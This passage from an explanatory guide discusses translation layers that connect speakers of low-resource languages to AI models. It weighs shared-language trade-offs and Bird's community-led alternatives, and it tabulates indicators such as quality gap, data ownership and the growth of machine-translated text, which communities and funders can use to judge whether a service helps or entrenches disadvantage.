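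His argument suggests that a country with dozens of languages should first build the layer for the languages people share, such as Swahili, Nigerian Pidgin or Chichewa. These languages usually have more text, so this would also avoid some of the worst translation. But it would disadvantage people who speak only their home language, who are probably older or have had less schooling than their neighbours. Relying on a bilingual relative is a poor solution for someone with a question about contraception or violence at home. An operator needs to find out how many people speak only a home language before deciding that the shared language is enough.

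Communities can also choose something other than a translation layer. In a talk, Bird (2024) lists three options: documenting a language, developing the full range of technology for it, and leaving its speakers to use the contact language for outside business. He prefers a fourth, in which local people and newcomers work together on tools that assist them. Examples in his 2022 paper include language-learning software and a way to search old, untranscribed recordings.

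### Indicators to track

A community or funder can look for signs that a particular service is reducing or entrenching the disadvantage. Most of this evidence is inexpensive to collect if someone plans for it before launch.

| What to track | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who the service reaches | Ask new users, aloud if necessary, whether they could have asked in English or another widely used language | Most of them could |
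| Quality gap | Put speakers' questions through the layer and careful English versions straight to the model, then have experts grade both | The gap grows from one year to the next |
| Need for the layer | Repeat the comparison with direct inference for each new model | Nobody has run it for a year |
| Local content | Count the answers that use documents written in the country or in the language | The share stays close to zero |
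| Public life | Count the forms, lessons and notices that local offices and schools issue in the language | Offices send people to the chatbot instead |
| Dependence | Run the service for a day with another supplier's translator, then another's model | It stops, or fails its usual test |
| Ownership of data | Ask who holds the recordings and who can license or delete them | Speakers have no copy and no say |
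| Money | Compare spending on speakers and on original text and recordings before and after launch | It falls once the service is running |
| Machine text | Have speakers read a random sample of new web pages and Wikipedia articles | The share of uncorrected translations rises |

Unless measurements start before the service opens, a community can't tell whether machine text rose because of the layer or was already rising. A sample of 100 web pages has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so it could detect a rise from 20% to 50% but not one from 20% to 25%. For forms and notices, a neighbouring district without the service is a useful comparison.

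Some signs are ambiguous. Bilingual users may choose English because they find it more natural for official business, as Bird would expect, or because they have learned that the service is worse in their own language. The operator can distinguish these explanations by checking whether users still choose English after the quality gap closes. Rising use is ambiguous too. If spending on original text is falling and nobody can replace the translator, the community is losing control even though it is gaining access.

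The operator shouldn't be the only one collecting these figures, since its next grant may depend on them. A university department, a farmers' association or a language board can do the sampling, and the contract can require the operator to hand over the records. The contract should also specify what happens to the recordings, the glossary and the translated sentences if the service closes, because the community would need them to start again with a different supplier.
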